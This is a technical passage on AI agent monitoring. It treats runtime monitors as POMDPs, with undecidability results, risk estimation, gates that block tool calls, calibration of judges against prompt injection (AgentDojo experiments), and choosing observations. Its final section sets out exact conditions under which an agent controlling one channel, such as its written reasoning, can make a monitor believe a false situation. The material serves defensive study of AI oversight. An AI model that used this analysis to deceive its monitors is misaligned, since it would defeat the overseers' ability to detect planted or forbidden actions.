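| Can it get as close to probability 1 as it likes? | no algorithm exists | exponential time |
| What is its best probability, to a given precision? | no algorithm exists | exponential time |
| Can it meet any given long-run requirement with probability 1? | no algorithm exists | exponential time |

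The third question is undecidable even if only a rough answer is needed. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) restates the known result that no algorithm can tell, for every model, whether the best probability of reaching the target is above 2/3 or below 1/3. An operator therefore cannot count on a general tool to determine whether any monitor can find the false account number with probability above 2/3.

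These results concern plays without a time limit. Over 30 days there are only finitely many possible logs and finitely many deterministic rules for responding to them. A program can in principle compare all these rules, and in a POMDP a randomised rule cannot do better than the best deterministic one.

### How occasional full information helps

In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) trace the undecidability to uncertainty that accumulates without limit. They first show that reasoning from belief supports can lead to wrong conclusions about long-run requirements here too, as it did for the hidden backups.

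A model is strongly revealing if every transition can also occur with a signal that identifies the new state. An auditor who, at each step, has a 1% chance of reporting the exact state would make any model strongly revealing. Belly and colleagues prove that belief supports give the right answer in strongly revealing models for all the usual long-run requirements. As with soundness, the answer depends only on which events are possible, not on how likely they are. Checking whether a model is strongly revealing takes only polynomial time.

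A model is weakly revealing if, under every strategy, the log identifies the exact state infinitely often with probability 1. This condition is enough for a requirement that something happen infinitely often, or only finitely often, but not for every combination of such requirements.

A modified version of the mailbox example can illustrate their counterexample. The supplier now sometimes cancels an invoice, which the log shows. After each payment or cancellation, a new case begins with the outsider in control again. The log therefore identifies the state at the start of each case. The company has to keep making payments forever, but only finitely many may go to outsiders.

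A monitor can achieve this with probability 1 by waiting *n* days in a case before making its *n*th payment. The expected number of wrong payments is then 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. But the support is {outsider in control, supplier in control} on every day of waiting, so the monitor cannot use it to decide when to pay. A monitor with finite memory has a longest wait. If that wait is ten days, at least 1 payment in 1,024 goes to an outsider on average, so wrong payments continue indefinitely. Belly and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve all weakly revealing models with requirements of this kind.

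If the mail provider sometimes confirmed that the supplier was back in control, the monitor could wait for a confirmation, but that may take a long time. Belly and colleagues describe weakly revealing models with *n* + 2 states in which the first revelation cannot come before step 2ⁿ − 1, which is more than a million steps for a model with 22 states.

Their method can also rule out a guarantee for models that reveal nothing. An operator first assumes that the monitor sees every state and solves that version in polynomial time. If this does not rule out a guarantee, the operator instead adds a small chance of revealing the state at every step and solves that model in exponential time. If the monitor cannot win with probability 1 even with this extra information, it cannot do so without it.

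Revelations that depend on chance help less when there is an opponent. Belly and colleagues prove that even if every transition has some chance of revealing the state, it remains undecidable whether a player can ensure, with probability 1, that something happens only finitely often. They note that such games become solvable if the state is certain to be revealed within a bounded number of steps.

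### Estimating the risk of the hidden state

Many monitors only have to assess how risky the situation is now, given the log so far, and do not need a guarantee about the indefinite future. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, compute this risk for systems that involve both chance and free choices. One of their examples is deciding whether an aircraft should land while an imprecise sensor tracks a vehicle near the runway.

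Let *r*(*s*) be the risk of being in state *s*, and let σ be one way of making all the free choices. The risk after log τ is

*R*(τ) = max over σ of Σ Pr_σ(*s* | τ) · *r*(*s*),

where the sum runs over all states. For payments, *r* can be 1 if the pending transfer is planted and 0 otherwise. If outsiders always plant instructions in 2 of 40 external items that lead to transfers, the risk after such an item is 5%. If an outsider can raise the number to 10 of 40, the risk is 25%. If the outsider can choose any number, the risk is 100%, and the estimate adds nothing to the belief support.

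A monitor can track the risk line by line. It updates one belief if the model has only chance, and one belief support if the model has only free choices. If the model has both, the monitor needs a set of beliefs, because each way of making the choices leads to a different one. Junges and colleagues describe models with 2*n* + 1 states in which 2ⁿ beliefs matter, which is over a million beliefs for 41 states.

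Dropping beliefs as a shortcut can be dangerous. In some models, whichever one the monitor drops, the log can continue in a way that makes it underestimate the risk. Rounding small probabilities to zero is no safer. If the payments monitor rounded its 5% down to 0, it would treat a later "dispute" line as impossible and have no basis for estimating the risk if one appeared.

Junges and colleagues therefore give a method that avoids tracking beliefs:

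1. Make a copy of the model's states for each line of the log.
2. Send every path that disagrees with the log back to the start.
3. From each state in the last copy, move to an outcome called "bad" with probability *r*(*s*), after scaling the risks to lie between 0 and 1.
4. Find the choices that make "bad" most likely, using linear programming.

In the payments example, 60% of transfers follow internal items. If the log shows an external item, these paths return to the start. The remaining 40% is made up of the 38% of all transfers that are genuine and the 2% that are planted, so the probability of ending in "bad" is 2/40, or 5%. The method takes polynomial time, but its memory use grows with the length of the log.

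Junges and colleagues ran both methods on 50 random logs per model, with a limit of one second per observation. The table shows how many logs each method processed through 500 observations without timing out.

| Model | States | Tracking beliefs | Copying the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, simple sensor | 20,910 | 50 | 50 |
| Airport, two-state sensor | 41,820 | 0 | 11 |
| Robot with a battery, two-state sensor | 90,145 | 50 | 46 |
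| Robot avoiding another with a hidden aim | 377,101 | 50 | 45 |
| Robot avoiding another with a limited view | 2,161 | 1 | 49 |

The smallest model was among the hardest for tracking beliefs because a single log could fit many states. The results also depended on the solver. A faster but numerically less robust solver let the copying method finish all 50 logs for the second airport model, but only 35 for the robot with a limited view.

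These estimates depend on the probabilities in the model. Two planted instructions in 40 items are compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 17%, at 95% confidence. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) builds monitors from learned models that allow for such uncertainty. It calls a monitor cautious if its risk estimate is never below that of an ideal monitor reading the same log. A cautious payments monitor might use the upper limit of 17% instead of the observed 5%. Even 17% could be too low if an outsider started planting more instructions.

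### Checking a monitor for missed and false alarms

A simpler monitor can raise alarms without calculating any risk while it runs. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) builds such monitors as finite automata, which read the log and keep a limited memory. The monitored system must be a known hidden Markov model, so the setting has no opponent. A monitor misses an alarm if it does not go off on a log whose risk is above an upper threshold, and it gives a false alarm if it goes off on a log whose risk is below a lower threshold. The two thresholds may be equal, and a correct monitor makes neither error on any log up to a chosen length.

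In one of their examples, a car may be on a dry road, on ice or off the road, but its sensor reads "icy" in both of the last two cases. The probability that the car is off the road is 10% after "dry, icy" and 13/22, or about 59%, after "dry, icy, icy". With a threshold of 25% and logs of up to three observations, a monitor that raises an alarm after two "icy" readings in a row is correct.

A monitor that is correct in this sense can still let forbidden actions through. With a threshold of 10%, a correct payments monitor would raise no alarm after external items, because their risk is only 5%. Both planted transfers would go out, and neither would count as a missed alarm.

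Checking a given monitor is coNP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm that the monitor gets a particular log wrong, but may need a very long search to show that no such log exists. Van der Maas and Junges turn this search into a planning problem, in which a planner picks observations one by one and tries to construct such a log.

They also use the check to build monitors. A learning program selects logs, and a risk calculation determines whether each should raise an alarm. When the program proposes a monitor, the checker either confirms it or returns a log that the monitor gets wrong, in which case the program proposes another.

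In tests, the checker took six seconds to prove that a monitor for a battery-powered robot missed no alarms on about 10²² logs. Another check, covering about 10¹⁸ logs, took 82 minutes. Longer logs can take much longer to check. For one monitor of the three-state car model, the search for false alarms took at most a second with logs of up to 10 observations but about 21 minutes with 25. An agent's session can easily exceed 25 observations.

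The paper compares its method with one that tested each proposed monitor on up to 100,000 random logs instead of proving it correct. In 6 of 38 cases, the monitor from random testing missed alarms, and the random logs had not exposed this. Random testing never produced a monitor that raised false alarms. Leaving a gap between the two thresholds, where either answer was acceptable, made the proven monitors two to five times smaller.

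Operators of language models rarely have a hidden Markov model of the system to check against. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) instead studies monitors that raise an alarm as soon as a safety score falls below a threshold. It defines the false-alarm risk as the probability of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence, and the missed-detection risk as the probability of no alarm in an unsafe one. The false-alarm risk therefore grows with the length of the session. If each safe step had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering an alarm, a safe session of 500 steps would have a 39% chance of at least one. Lowering the threshold makes false alarms rarer but lets more unsafe sequences pass. Both risks are averages over the sequences an operator expects, so an outsider who finds an unsafe sequence that escapes the monitor can raise the miss rate by sending it repeatedly.

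## How much permitted work a monitor must block

When a monitor blocks actions, each false alarm stops permitted work. The amount of permitted work it must block depends on what it can observe. The table compares three monitors on the 100 transfers in the payments example. All three are sound, and each blocks as few transfers as it can given what it observes.

| What the monitor sees | Planted transfers blocked (of 2) | Genuine transfers blocked (of 98) |
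|---|---|---|
| only "transfer proposed" | 2 | 98 |
| the whole log, which it remembers | 2 | 38 |
| the log and the source of each instruction | 2 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the monitor uses the source correctly, but one of the language models in Ray's tests ignored the source. The row also leaves out what it takes to find the source.

With only the log, the company blocks 38 genuine transfers to stop 2 thefts. Blocking them is worthwhile if a theft costs more than 19 times as much as a false block. A theft probably does cost that much for payments, where a false block means that an invoice is paid late and a clerk spends some time on it.

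In this game, one sound monitor blocks no more than any other sound monitor with the same view. *Discussion on Supervisory Control by Solving Automata Equation* (2009) points out that some games have no such monitor. Suppose the company may pay a bill by card or by transfer but must not pay it twice. The monitor can open or close each channel but can't see when a payment goes through. Opening either channel alone is sound, but opening both allows a double payment, so the operator has to decide which permitted payments to give up. A monitor that saw the payments could open both channels and close them after the first payment.

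### Policies that a gate can enforce exactly

Ray studies gates, which are monitors that decide on each action before it takes irreversible effect. A gate relies on predicates, yes-or-no tests such as "this payee is on the approved list". Suppose for now that these tests are always correct.

Besides soundness, Ray requires transparency, a term that Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), use for leaving runs that already obey the policy unchanged. A gate with both properties stops every violation and never interferes with a run that complies throughout. Ray proves that such a gate exists for a policy exactly when two conditions hold:

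- The policy is a safety objective, so any violation shows in a finite stretch of actions.
- The gate can work out, from the past actions and the predicates, whether a stretch already contains a violation.

(The policy must also permit at least one run.) If both conditions hold, the gate refuses any action that would complete a violation and allows everything else. In Ray's model a blocked action has no effect, so blocking never causes a violation. That assumption fails for the database migration, where stopping the agent could do harm.

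If the policy is not a safety objective, some infinite run violates it even though the run up to any step could still continue into a compliant one. A transparent gate therefore has to allow every step, so it allows the whole violating run and is not sound.

"Every payment is later confirmed" is a policy of this kind. A confirmation can still arrive any length of time after a payment, so no finite part of a run violates the policy. If the gate allows the first payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot reverse the payment. If the gate blocks the payment, it also blocks it in runs where the confirmation would have followed.

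Ligatti and colleagues show that more powerful monitors can enforce some policies that are not safety objectives. Such a monitor could hold a payment until confirmation arrives, but only if the payment can be delayed.

The gate cannot enforce a deadline such as "every payment is confirmed within 24 hours", even though this is a safety objective, because it cannot stop the clock or make the supplier reply. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and gives conditions for enforcing a policy when both occur. The company could instead require confirmation before payment. The gate can enforce that rule, but the rule also forbids paying first and confirming afterwards.

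Schneider notes in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that enforcing a stricter policy than necessary never violates the original safety policy but may forbid runs that the original allows.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of an exact gate. The gate checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It takes its facts from the live database and a record of earlier events, and it ignores any statement about approval in a document. If a fact it needs is missing, it blocks the call.

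On a customer-service benchmark with five language models, agents without the gate made at least 33 changes the rules forbid, and agents with the gate made none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the gate only refused calls. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, which did not differ significantly from the rate without the gate.

The gate blocked much more permitted work on a second benchmark, which tests prompt injection. There it had evidence that the agent was allowed to read records, but none that anyone had authorised changes. Success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, success stayed at about 75%. The gate blocked permitted actions because, like the action-only payments monitor, it lacked the evidence to clear them.

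A gate can sometimes reduce the harm of a false block by replacing the action with a safer one, such as a draft payment that a clerk can release. If a draft does a tenth as much harm as a refusal, 38 false blocks that produce drafts do as much harm as 3.8 refusals. Ray proves that replacement does not extend the range of policies a gate can enforce exactly. The replacement must itself be permitted, and the guarantee no longer holds if a clerk approves a planted payment.

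### The lowest false-block rate for a given miss rate

A list of approved payees cannot show whether an invoice contains a planted instruction, so many gates use a judge, often a language model, that sometimes makes mistakes. The judge's miss rate is the share of forbidden actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of permitted actions it blocks.

Suppose a judge grades every proposed action red, amber or green, with the following frequencies.

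| Grade | Share of forbidden actions | Share of permitted actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 70% | 5% | 14 |
| Amber | 25% | 15% | 1.7 |
| Green | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

The ratio shows how much blocking each grade contributes to catching violations, relative to the permitted work lost. The best gate blocks the grade with the highest ratio first and works downwards until its miss rate is low enough. Blocking only red gives a miss rate of 30% and a false-block rate of 5%. Blocking amber as well lowers the miss rate to 5% but raises the false-block rate to 20%. To reach a miss rate of exactly 10%, the gate blocks every red action and a random 80% of amber ones, for a false-block rate of 17%.

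No other rule that uses the same grades can do better. Ray derives this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933. Let *p*₁(*i*) and *p*₀(*i*) be the probabilities that a forbidden and a permitted action give the gate information *i*, and let φ(*i*) be the probability that a rule blocks on seeing *i*. The rule's miss rate β and false-block rate α are

β = 1 − Σ *p*₁(*i*) φ(*i*) and α = Σ *p*₀(*i*) φ(*i*).

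Let φ\* be a rule that blocks whenever *p*₁(*i*)/*p*₀(*i*) is above some cut-off *t* > 0 and allows whenever it is below. At the cut-off itself it may choose at random. Compare it with any other rule φ by looking at the sum

Σ (φ\*(*i*) − φ(*i*)) (*p*₁(*i*) − *t* *p*₀(*i*)).

No term in this sum is negative. Where the second bracket is positive, φ\* always blocks, so the first bracket cannot be negative. Where the second bracket is negative, φ\* never blocks, so the first bracket cannot be positive. Multiplying out the sum gives

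*t*(α\* − α) ≤ β − β\*.

If φ misses no more than φ\*, the right-hand side is zero or less, so α\* is at most α. This means φ blocks at least as much permitted work as φ\*.

The proof covers every way of processing the same information, including a second program that rechecks the first one's decisions. For example, both stages of Claude Code's classifier read the same text apart from the final instruction, so neither can do better than the best rule for that text.

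More information may make a particular judge worse, even though it can only improve the best possible rule. Anthropic's classifier became worse at catching overeager actions when it could read the agent's messages and tool results. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

If the miss rate must be zero, the gate has to block every observation that a forbidden action could produce, however small the probability. With the red, amber and green grades, it has to block everything, because 5% of forbidden actions are graded green. The payments monitor has to block all 40 external transfers for the same reason.

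### How misses add up over an episode

An agent may propose many forbidden actions in one episode, which is a single run of a task. If all *H* proposals are forbidden and the gate misses each one independently with probability β, the probability of at least one miss is

*R* = 1 − (1 − β)ᴴ.

If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of missing each forbidden proposal, and an agent makes 50 proposals that are all forbidden, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. If each proposal had only a 2% chance of being forbidden, the chance that a forbidden one gets through would be about 1%.

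To keep the risk at 5% over 50 forbidden proposals, the gate needs a miss rate of about 0.1%. With the red, amber and green grades, it would have to block about 98% of permitted actions to reach that rate.

In practice, misses are often not independent. A judge may always miss a particular wording, so that one attempt is enough, or always catch it, so that even 50 attempts fail.

### When a block changes what the agent does next

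These calculations assume that the agent's later proposals don't depend on what the gate has blocked. But an agent may respond to a block by giving up, retrying or looking for another route. Ray uses two systems, each of which makes two proposals per episode, to show how this can change the amount of permitted work the gate must block.

In both systems, the first proposal is forbidden with probability *q*, and the judge gives every proposal the same score. If the gate allows the first proposal, the second is always permitted. The systems therefore produce identical records when no gate is running, and the judge's error rates are the same. They differ only after a block, when the next proposal is always permitted in system A but is forbidden with probability *p* in system B.

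The scores give no information, so a gate that must never miss has to block the first proposal in both systems. In system A, it can then allow the second. In system B, it has to block that one too. The expected number of permitted actions it blocks per episode is

- 1 − *q* in system A
- (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*) in system B.

If *q* is 5% and *p* is 50%, the losses are 0.95 and 1.45. No analysis of ungated records and judge scores can show which loss to expect, so the operator has to observe how the agent reacts to blocks.

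An agent's reaction to a block can depend on whether the gate explains it. In the customer-service tests by Sankar and colleagues, one small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions when the gate gave no explanation, and 144 blocked calls for 104 actions when it did. Across all five models, explanations raised the share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. According to Anthropic, a false block in Claude Code usually sets the agent back by only one retry.

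### Choosing blocks with the agent's reaction in mind

If the operator has a finite model of the agent that includes its reactions to blocks, a computer can find the gate with the fewest false blocks for a given risk. After each event, the gate updates its belief. Let *m*ₜ(*b*, *d*) be the probability that the gate has belief *b* at step *t* and makes decision *d*. Ray uses a standard method for POMDPs, which chooses these probabilities to

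minimise Σ *m*ₜ(*b*, *d*) *c*ₜ(*b*, *d*), subject to Σ *m*ₜ(*b*, *d*) *r*ₜ(*b*, *d*) ≤ δ.

Here *c*ₜ is the expected loss from blocking permitted work, *r*ₜ is the probability that the decision causes the episode's first violation, and δ is the largest acceptable risk for an episode. Further equations ensure that the probability of reaching each belief matches the decisions and reactions that lead to it. All the expressions are linear in *m*, so the problem is a linear program. If any gate meets the risk limit, some optimal gate uses at most two deterministic rules, picking one at random at the start of each episode.

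The method also gives a rule for a single decision. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is forbidden, *w* the cost of blocking a permitted action, and λ the price put on a violation. Let Γ be the expected future cost after a block minus the expected future cost after allowing the action. The gate should block when

λ*p* − *w*(1 − *p*) ≥ Γ.

For an external transfer, *p* is 5%. If *w* is 1 and λ is 30, the left-hand side is 1.5 − 0.95 = 0.55. If the agent's reaction does not change future costs, Γ is zero and the gate should block the transfer. If a block leads to retries that add 0.7 to future costs, the gate should allow the transfer, because 0.7 is greater than 0.55.

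Ray works through a small example in which the first proposal gets a high score 40% of the time and a low score otherwise. A high score means an 80% chance of a violation, and a low score means 20%. Allowing the proposal ends the episode, while blocking it leads to one more proposal. The second proposal always gets the same score, but it is forbidden 60% of the time after a blocked high score and only 2% of the time after a blocked low score.

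With the risk limit at 5%, the best gate uses one of two rules in each episode. In about 65% of episodes, it blocks the first proposal whatever its score, then allows the second only if the first score was low. In the other 35%, it allows the first proposal if its score is low and blocks both proposals if the first score is high. On average, this gate blocks 0.551 permitted actions per episode. The best gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.863, and the best gate with a fixed rule for each score blocks 1.137. As in the payments log, a gate that remembers earlier observations blocks less permitted work.

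This is a constructed model with known probabilities. Ray does not estimate such a model for a real agent. An operator who gets the reactions wrong may choose the wrong gate.

### A guarantee from calibration

An operator can get a weaker guarantee without a model of the agent by calibrating the judge on past violations. Ray gives this procedure for a judge that assigns higher scores to riskier actions:

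1. Collect *n* forbidden actions and the judge's score for each.
2. Choose the acceptable risk δ for an episode of *H* steps.
3. Compute (*n* + 1)δ/*H* and round it down to a whole number *k*.
4. Set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score and block every action that scores at least that much. If *k* is zero, block everything.

The main assumption is that new forbidden actions are exchangeable with the collected ones, meaning that every ordering of the old and new actions is equally likely. If there are no ties, a new forbidden action's score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 ranks. The gate misses the action only if its score is among the lowest *k*. This has probability *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at most δ/*H*. Adding this up over *H* steps gives a total risk of at most δ, even if the steps are not independent.

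*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves a more general result for any bounded loss that never increases as the threshold becomes stricter. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples and future episodes, so a particular threshold may do worse than the guarantee.

For one-step episodes with a 5% risk limit and 99 past violations, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score (*k* = 5). For 50-step episodes, the same 99 violations give *k* = 0, and the gate blocks everything. The company would need at least 999 violations to avoid this. With 2 planted instructions per 100 transfers, it would have to record and check about 50,000 transfers to collect that many.

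Calibrating on whole episodes removes the factor *H*, so as few as 19 recorded episodes can support a 5% limit without forcing the monitor to block everything. The limit holds only if future episodes as a whole resemble the recorded ones.

Ray tested the calibration on 23 judges, using 97 ordinary instructions and 35 attackers' instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. With a 5% limit on misses, every judge had to block everything, because each half of the split data contained too few attacks. With a 10% limit, a judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of ordinary instructions. With a 20% limit, the same judge missed 13.8% of attacks, but the upper confidence bound was 26.4%, too high to confirm that it met the limit. Ray tested the instructions without the agent's earlier actions or tool results, and error rates could differ in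 actual use.

Tampering with what the monitor reads can void a calibrated guarantee, because new violations may then no longer resemble those used for calibration.

### What happened when gated agents ran

Ray also ran an agent with a gate in place, so that the agent could react when the gate blocked a tool call. The gate blocked any call that its judge scored at or above a threshold. The agent used a small open model with 7 billion parameters and worked on AgentDojo tasks in which tool results contained planted instructions. Each row of the table covers 949 episodes.

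| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge's gate clearly reduced attacks, but it blocked most of what the agent tried to do. The larger judge's effect was not statistically significant across the task groups. The table does not show that small judges are safer, because the smaller judge had a lower threshold.

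Much of the work was lost with no safety benefit. In the 560 office-work episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate. The stricter gate still blocked 85% of calls in those episodes, and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Ray reran the other 389 episodes and compared each one with and without a gate. 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking a call can steer the agent into an attack that would otherwise have failed. Some of these cases may be noise, since even without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded in these episodes the first time and 38 in the rerun.

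*RAIL Guard* (2026) gives some evidence in the other direction. In 31 cases where an agent revised its plan after safety feedback, it never switched to a different unsafe call. Task completion stayed between 34% and 38% across the gates tested, while the share of safe behaviour rose from 89.4% to 92.9%. But with only 31 cases, the true switching rate could plausibly be as high as about 9%. The agents also received feedback, whereas Ray's gate only dropped calls.

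A judge's results on isolated instructions poorly predicted its value in a running agent. Gemma-2-9B was among the better judges in the calibration tests, but none of the three thresholds Ray tried with it significantly reduced attacks on two groups of tasks. In banking, the strictest threshold blocked 35% of calls and cut successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144, while task completion fell from 41% to 33%.

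Ray tested only a few judges and thresholds, so a better gate for the same agent may exist. Even without a gate, the agent completed only a quarter of its tasks. A more capable agent might find more permitted routes around a false block, or more forbidden ones.

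## Choosing what else to observe

All 38 false blocks in the payments example happen because the log does not record whether an outsider planted the instruction. An operator who can add observations should add only those that would change the monitor's decisions.

### Finding the facts worth observing

The belief supports show where to look:

1. List the mixed belief supports that can arise.
2. For each one, find a hidden fact that divides it into parts, so that within each part one choice is right for every state.
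3. Estimate what it costs to observe that fact and what the monitor loses without it.
4. Add the observation to the model, including the ways it can fail, and run the fixed-point test again.

The payments monitor has a decision to make in only one mixed support, {G′, P′}. Its two states differ in the source of the instruction, which a clerk can check by reading the item and phoning the supplier. In the model, this check is a third choice for the monitor, "inspect", which leads to a state with the observation "source genuine" or "source planted". The monitor then allows or blocks the transfer.

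The table gives the average results per 100 transfers, assuming that the clerk is always right.

| Rule | Inspections | Genuine transfers blocked | Planted transfers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect every transfer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspect after external items only | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspect a random half of those, block the rest | 20 | 19 | 0 |
| Inspect a random half of those, allow the rest | 20 | 0 | 1 |
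| Block after external items, never inspect | 0 | 38 | 0 |

Inspecting the 60 transfers that follow internal items gains nothing, because their support is already {I′}. For the other 40, let *c* be the cost of an inspection and *w* the cost of a false block. Blocking costs 0.95*w* per transfer on average, since 38 of the 40 are genuine, so inspecting costs less if *c* is below 0.95*w*. Inspecting half and blocking the rest costs 20*c* + 19*w*. This is halfway between the costs of inspecting all 40 and blocking all 40, so it makes sense only if the clerks can manage no more than 20 inspections. Inspecting half and allowing the rest is not sound, because it lets one planted transfer through on average, and at least one about three times in four.

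In the database migration, a query that compares the two columns would show whether the copying finished. Adding this observation would make a sound monitor possible where none was before, as well as reduce false blocks.

The observation also has to arrive before the payment goes out, so a supplier's dispute would come too late. Some facts are easier to record early than to recover later. If the assistant saves an account number on Monday and pays it on Thursday, the log can record on Monday which item the number came from. Without that record, a clerk checking on Thursday might have to search through every item the assistant has read.

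### The optimal observability problem

When a model has many mixed supports, one observation may help with several of them, and the cheapest combination can be hard to find by hand. Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024), in *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, study this choice as the optimal observability problem. They start with a Markov decision process *M*, which is a POMDP whose controller sees every state. Each step has a cost, and the controller tries to reach a goal cheaply. The designer then decides what the controller will see instead of the full state. Given a budget *B* and a threshold τ, the problem asks whether some function *obs* can give each non-goal state one of at most *B* labels so that

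MinCost(*M*⟨*obs*⟩) ≤ τ.

Here *M*⟨*obs*⟩ is the POMDP in which the controller sees only the labels, and MinCost is its lowest expected total cost.

What the labels distinguish matters as much as how many there are. In a version of one of their examples, a robot starts at random on one of four squares in a row, two on each side of a goal. If two labels show which side it is on, it reaches the goal in 1.5 steps on average, the same as if it saw its exact position. If the two labels instead show its distance from the goal, squares at the same distance on opposite sides look alike but require opposite moves. A robot that has no memory and moves at random then needs 5 steps on average.

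Konsta and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve the design problem in general. Their proof starts from a question known to be undecidable, which is whether a controller in a given POMDP can keep its expected cost below a threshold. They turn any such POMDP into a design problem in which only the original labels work. Each action has one copy per label, and using a copy that doesn't match the state's original label leads to infinite cost. An algorithm that solved the design problem would therefore solve the undecidable one.

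The problem becomes decidable if the controller has no memory and reacts only to the current label. It is NP-complete for deterministic controllers, so a computer can quickly check a proposed set of labels and a strategy, but finding them may take a very long time. If the controller may randomise, the problem can be solved in polynomial space.

In a variant called the sensor selection problem, each state has its own sensor, and the designer can switch on at most *B* of them. The controller sees the exact state if its sensor is on and nothing otherwise. For memoryless controllers, this problem can again be solved in polynomial space. On a three-by-three grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, sensors on the other two squares of the right-hand column are enough to achieve the shortest possible average route, 2.25 steps. The robot moves down when it gets a sensor reading and right when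 it doesn't. If the two sensors are instead on the middle and right squares of the top row, the best average is 2.75 steps.

These results concern average cost under known probabilities. Choosing observations that allow a sound monitor is a decidable problem, even for monitors with memory, because the operator can run the fixed-point test on each combination of available log fields. Ten optional fields give 1,024 combinations, but the operator can skip many of them because if a combination does not allow a sound monitor, none of its subsets do either.

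### Faster searches

The programs that Konsta and colleagues tested handled models with a few hundred states. Zvizdenco, Bosquetti and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains*, first improved the way the problem is written for the solver, then developed a method that groups states before searching:

1. Solve the problem as if the controller saw every state, and list the best actions in each state.
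2. Put states with the same list into one group.
3. Combine the groups into at most *B* labels, preferring combinations in which all states with the same label share a best action.
4. Calculate the controller's cost for each combination in turn until one meets the threshold.

In the three-by-three grid, the best action is "down" in two squares, "right" in two others, and either one in the remaining four. Those four can share a label with either pair, so two labels are enough.

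The table shows the number of states in the largest models each method solved, for memoryless controllers that may randomise. The budget was the smallest that allows the best possible cost.

| Model | Konsta and colleagues | Improved encoding | Grouping states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 249 | 1,001 | 100,001 |
| Grid | 400 | 400 | 100,489 |
| Maze | 16 | 266 | 100,001 |

For a 20-by-20 grid, with the threshold set at the lowest possible cost, the 2024 program took 19 seconds and the grouping method took 0.006 seconds, though they ran on different computers. For deterministic controllers, the grouping method solved a line with 200,001 states.

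The speed depends on having enough labels; when there are enough, the first combination the method tries is optimal. With fewer labels, the method can miss a solution, because it never gives different labels to states in the same group. Two states may share a best action but differ in which other action would be disastrous, so any workable labeling may have to give them different labels. Zvizdenco and colleagues report solving a grid with 49 states and a maze with 61 using one label fewer than optimal performance requires.

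For a monitor that can only allow or block, the number of labels is a poor measure of how hard it is to observe what the monitor needs. If a monitor that saw everything could be sound, two labels would always be enough, one for states where it allows and one for states where it blocks. The hard part is finding out which label applies. Sensor selection is closer to an operator's problem because it counts the sources that have to be switched on, but it treats them all as equally hard to observe.

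### When another monitor helps

An operator can also add another monitor. According to Mahran, this increases what the monitors can tell apart together if and only if the new monitor distinguishes two situations that no existing monitor can.

The three situations in which a transfer is pending illustrate this. Suppose one monitor reads the log and another sees whether the supplier has confirmed the receiving account. Suppliers always confirm genuine accounts and never confirm planted ones. Internal items, such as expense claims, involve no supplier, so they never have a confirmation.

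| What the company uses | Internal, genuine (I′) | External, genuine (G′) | External, planted (P′) | Genuine transfers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | internal | external | external | 38 |
| Log, read by two models | internal | external | external | 38 |
| Confirmations | none | confirmed | none | 60 |
| Log and confirmations | internal, none | external, confirmed | external, none | 0 |

On its own, the confirmation monitor is worse than the log because it cannot distinguish an expense claim from a theft. Together, they distinguish all three situations and block only the planted transfers. A second model that reads the same log cannot distinguish any more situations than the first, however capable it is.

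Mahran notes that asking one judge several times likewise adds no distinctions, although averaging the answers may reduce random errors. Asking different models may not add many either. He cites Goel and colleagues, who found that frontier models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

A monitor can meet the criterion without being useful. For example, a monitor that reports the currency of each invoice separates many situations, but it doesn't change any decision if planted instructions occur in every currency. To be useful, the new distinction has to divide a mixed support.

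### What an agent can hide in a channel it controls

Some of what a monitor reads may come from the agent itself, such as a model's written reasoning. Mahran calls each source of a monitor's readings a channel. He assumes the agent can make one channel show anything, while all the others show their true readings. The monitor accepts a set of readings only if a single situation would produce all of them.

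If the true situation is *s*, the agent can make the monitor believe in a situation *s*′ that normally looks different exactly when two conditions hold:

- Every channel the agent does not control gives the same reading in *s* and *s*′.
- The channel it controls gives different readings in *s* and *s*′.

This holds because the other channels show their true readings for *s*, so the monitor can accept *s*′ only if *s*′ would produce the same readings. The two situations must differ on the controlled channel, or the monitor could not tell them apart. Conversely, if both conditions hold, the agent can show the reading for *s*′ on the controlled channel, and the readings on all the other channels will be consistent with it.

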